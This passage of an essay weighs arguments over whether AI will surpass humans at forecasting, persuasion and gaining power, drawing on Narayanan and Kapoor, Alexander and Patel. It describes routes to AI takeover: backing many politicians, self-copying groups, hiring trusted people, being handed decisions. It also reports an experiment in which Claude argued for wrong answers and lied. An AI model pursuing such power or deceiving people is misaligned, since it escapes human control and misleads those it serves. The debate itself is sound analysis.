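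AI's forecasting had been improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best AI would match professional forecasters around the end of 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a later estimate, mid-2027, from the Forecasting Research Institute.

Neither date would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than people, and it could match people without doing so. They also mentioned teams with simple tools. At the same rate of improvement, AI would pass the best human team between spring 2027 and spring 2028. *AI is Not Normal Technology* was therefore premature in listing this forecast among those that events were already proving wrong, though the forecast may be proved wrong soon.

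### How much better could a forecaster get?

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there is little room to improve forecasts. In these markets people bet on what will happen, and the prices serve as forecasts. The study found that the markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sports and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. If thousands of people with money at stake can barely beat a simple model, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

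Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep it that way, for example with salary caps that stop rich teams from hiring all the best players. He compares sport with world events using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. In the sports study, the markets beat that score by 0.04, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, beat it by 0.13. Good forecasters can therefore predict much more about world events than about sport.

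Alexander bases his guesses about where AI might level off on the size of earlier advances. If AI improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would reach a score of 56. If it improved on the best human team by as much as that team improved on earlier forecasters, it would reach 65. He gets 85 from a comparison with chess, where computers can now beat the best players despite starting about two and a half pawns down. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

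These scores seem less impressive when expressed as probabilities. Suppose a market gives an event a 50% chance, and the event will happen. Alexander estimates that an AI with a score of 56 would on average assign it a probability of 54%, and one with a score of 85 would assign it 62%.

But an average of 54% can hide a valuable advantage. Suppose that on questions where the market puts the probability at 50%, the AI forecasts 64% half the time and 36% the other half, and that events happen exactly as often as it forecasts. Among the events that do happen, its forecast was 64% for about two-thirds and 36% for the rest, which averages 54%. If it always bet on the likelier outcome at the market's price, it would win 64% of its bets and make an average profit of 28 cents per dollar bet. A field can therefore have enough headroom to make someone rich even if the best possible forecaster is often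 wrong.

Alexander thinks forecasting will be a good guide to other skills. If AI levels off near the best humans at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion as well. But the two tasks have different limits, because a forecaster can't affect who wins an election, while a persuader who gets an unexpected answer can try something else.

Other sceptics argue that all social skills have low ceilings because chance plays a large part in social life. Few politicians have risen to power more than once or in more than one country, as we would expect if most succeeded because they happened to suit their time. However, few people get to try twice. Chance also matters less to anyone who can make many attempts. An AI, for example, could support a hundred ambitious politicians and concentrate on the few who did well. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters also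 count against a low ceiling.

### Does a £1 donation count as acting against one's interest?

In the donation experiment described earlier, AI increased giving by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Taken at face value, this result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, because the canvassers were trained and the participants gave up money they could have kept.

However, this is a weak test of what they had in mind because the £1, like the £20 bonus they had already objected to, was a small sum that people could give to charity. A harder test would give participants £100 and have the persuader ask for it without offering any good cause.

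The quiz in which Claude argued for wrong answers comes closer in one respect, since people who believed it lost money and got nothing in return. But its human persuaders were untrained. Nobody has compared AI with skilled con artists at talking people into something that does them serious harm, and such a study would be hard to run ethically.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites cases including suicides after long conversations with chatbots and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly with a chatbot's encouragement. These cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to terrible decisions, but they don't show that it was more persuasive than a person would have been, or that the same people would have been safe without it.

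### Does success in mathematics mean success in every field?

In November 2026 Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

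Patel's argument, much like Bostrom's, depends on AI doing AI research, rather than on the assumption that a model good at mathematics must be good at everything. He thinks this research resembles the mathematics that AI does best, because a program can often measure whether a new idea works. Once AI matches the best researchers, he expects it to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting systems would be more capable in general, not just better at research.

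Some evidence supports the first part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because the company uses AI in research. The philosopher Toby Ord cautions that AI has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or discovering new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies mostly need methods that work, so trying many ideas is more useful to them than to mathematicians.

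The step from better AI research to better skills of every kind is harder to defend. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. One critic told him that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat. Patel answers that suitable measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods that work well for one task tend to work well for others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also works well for generating images.

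None of his measures involves influencing people. A general method can still need data from each field, and data on who changed their mind is expensive to collect. On this argument alone, AI could become superb at research well before it became superb at manipulation.

Faster learning could close that gap. A model that could master a new game after playing it only a few times might also learn how to win people over after only a few conversations. If automated research produced such models, we would have much less reason to expect social skills to lag behind. Measuring how quickly new models learn from little experience would therefore be more informative than counting the theorems they prove.

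Experts disagree about how soon this might happen. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI that is more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows. An AI might do that by hacking, so we can infer little about persuasion from his estimate.

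### Could AI gain power without outwitting anyone?

Patel still thinks intelligence is useful, but that its benefits go mostly to groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel notes that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to how well countries do. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because rich countries can afford more schooling, which raises IQ.

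If groups are what matter, AI has an obvious advantage. In a reply to Patel, one reader pointed out that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and the copies can share memories. Patel expects AI-run companies to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary ways companies do, without a single mastermind.

Copies have weaknesses too. A thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less useful than a thousand different experts. They may also share a reputation. In the quiz, people trusted Claude less after they detected one of its lies, and if the news spread, one copy's lie could make people distrust all the others.

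Some defenders of the original argument reply that a slight edge would be enough if AI could use it often enough. If an AI had a 52% chance of winning each of a series of independent contests for equal stakes, it would have about an 89% chance of winning more than it lost over 1,000 contests, and it would be almost certain to be ahead after 10,000.

Prediction markets show both how well this can work and its limits. The founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. It did not need to forecast better than the best people, because it could search hundreds of markets for mistakes every week. When Alexander asked whether it could multiply its money as much again, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy profits and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Struggles for political power are even less suited to this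 approach, because there are few of them and opponents who lose once will change their tactics.

Like their opponents, people would have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this comparison credits humans with every improvement in AI. It also points out that teams of a person and a computer once seemed to be the strongest chess players, but that the person had become useless by about 2013. If the same happened in politics or business, people could protect themselves only by doing what their own AI advised.

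The essay also responds to Patel's remark about physicists by arguing that powerful people don't need to be geniuses because they can hire them. An AI with money could hire people too, including people whom others already trust. It might even gain authority without paying for it. If its advice was usually good, governments and companies might let it make more and more of their decisions, even if it was no better than a politician at winning an argument.
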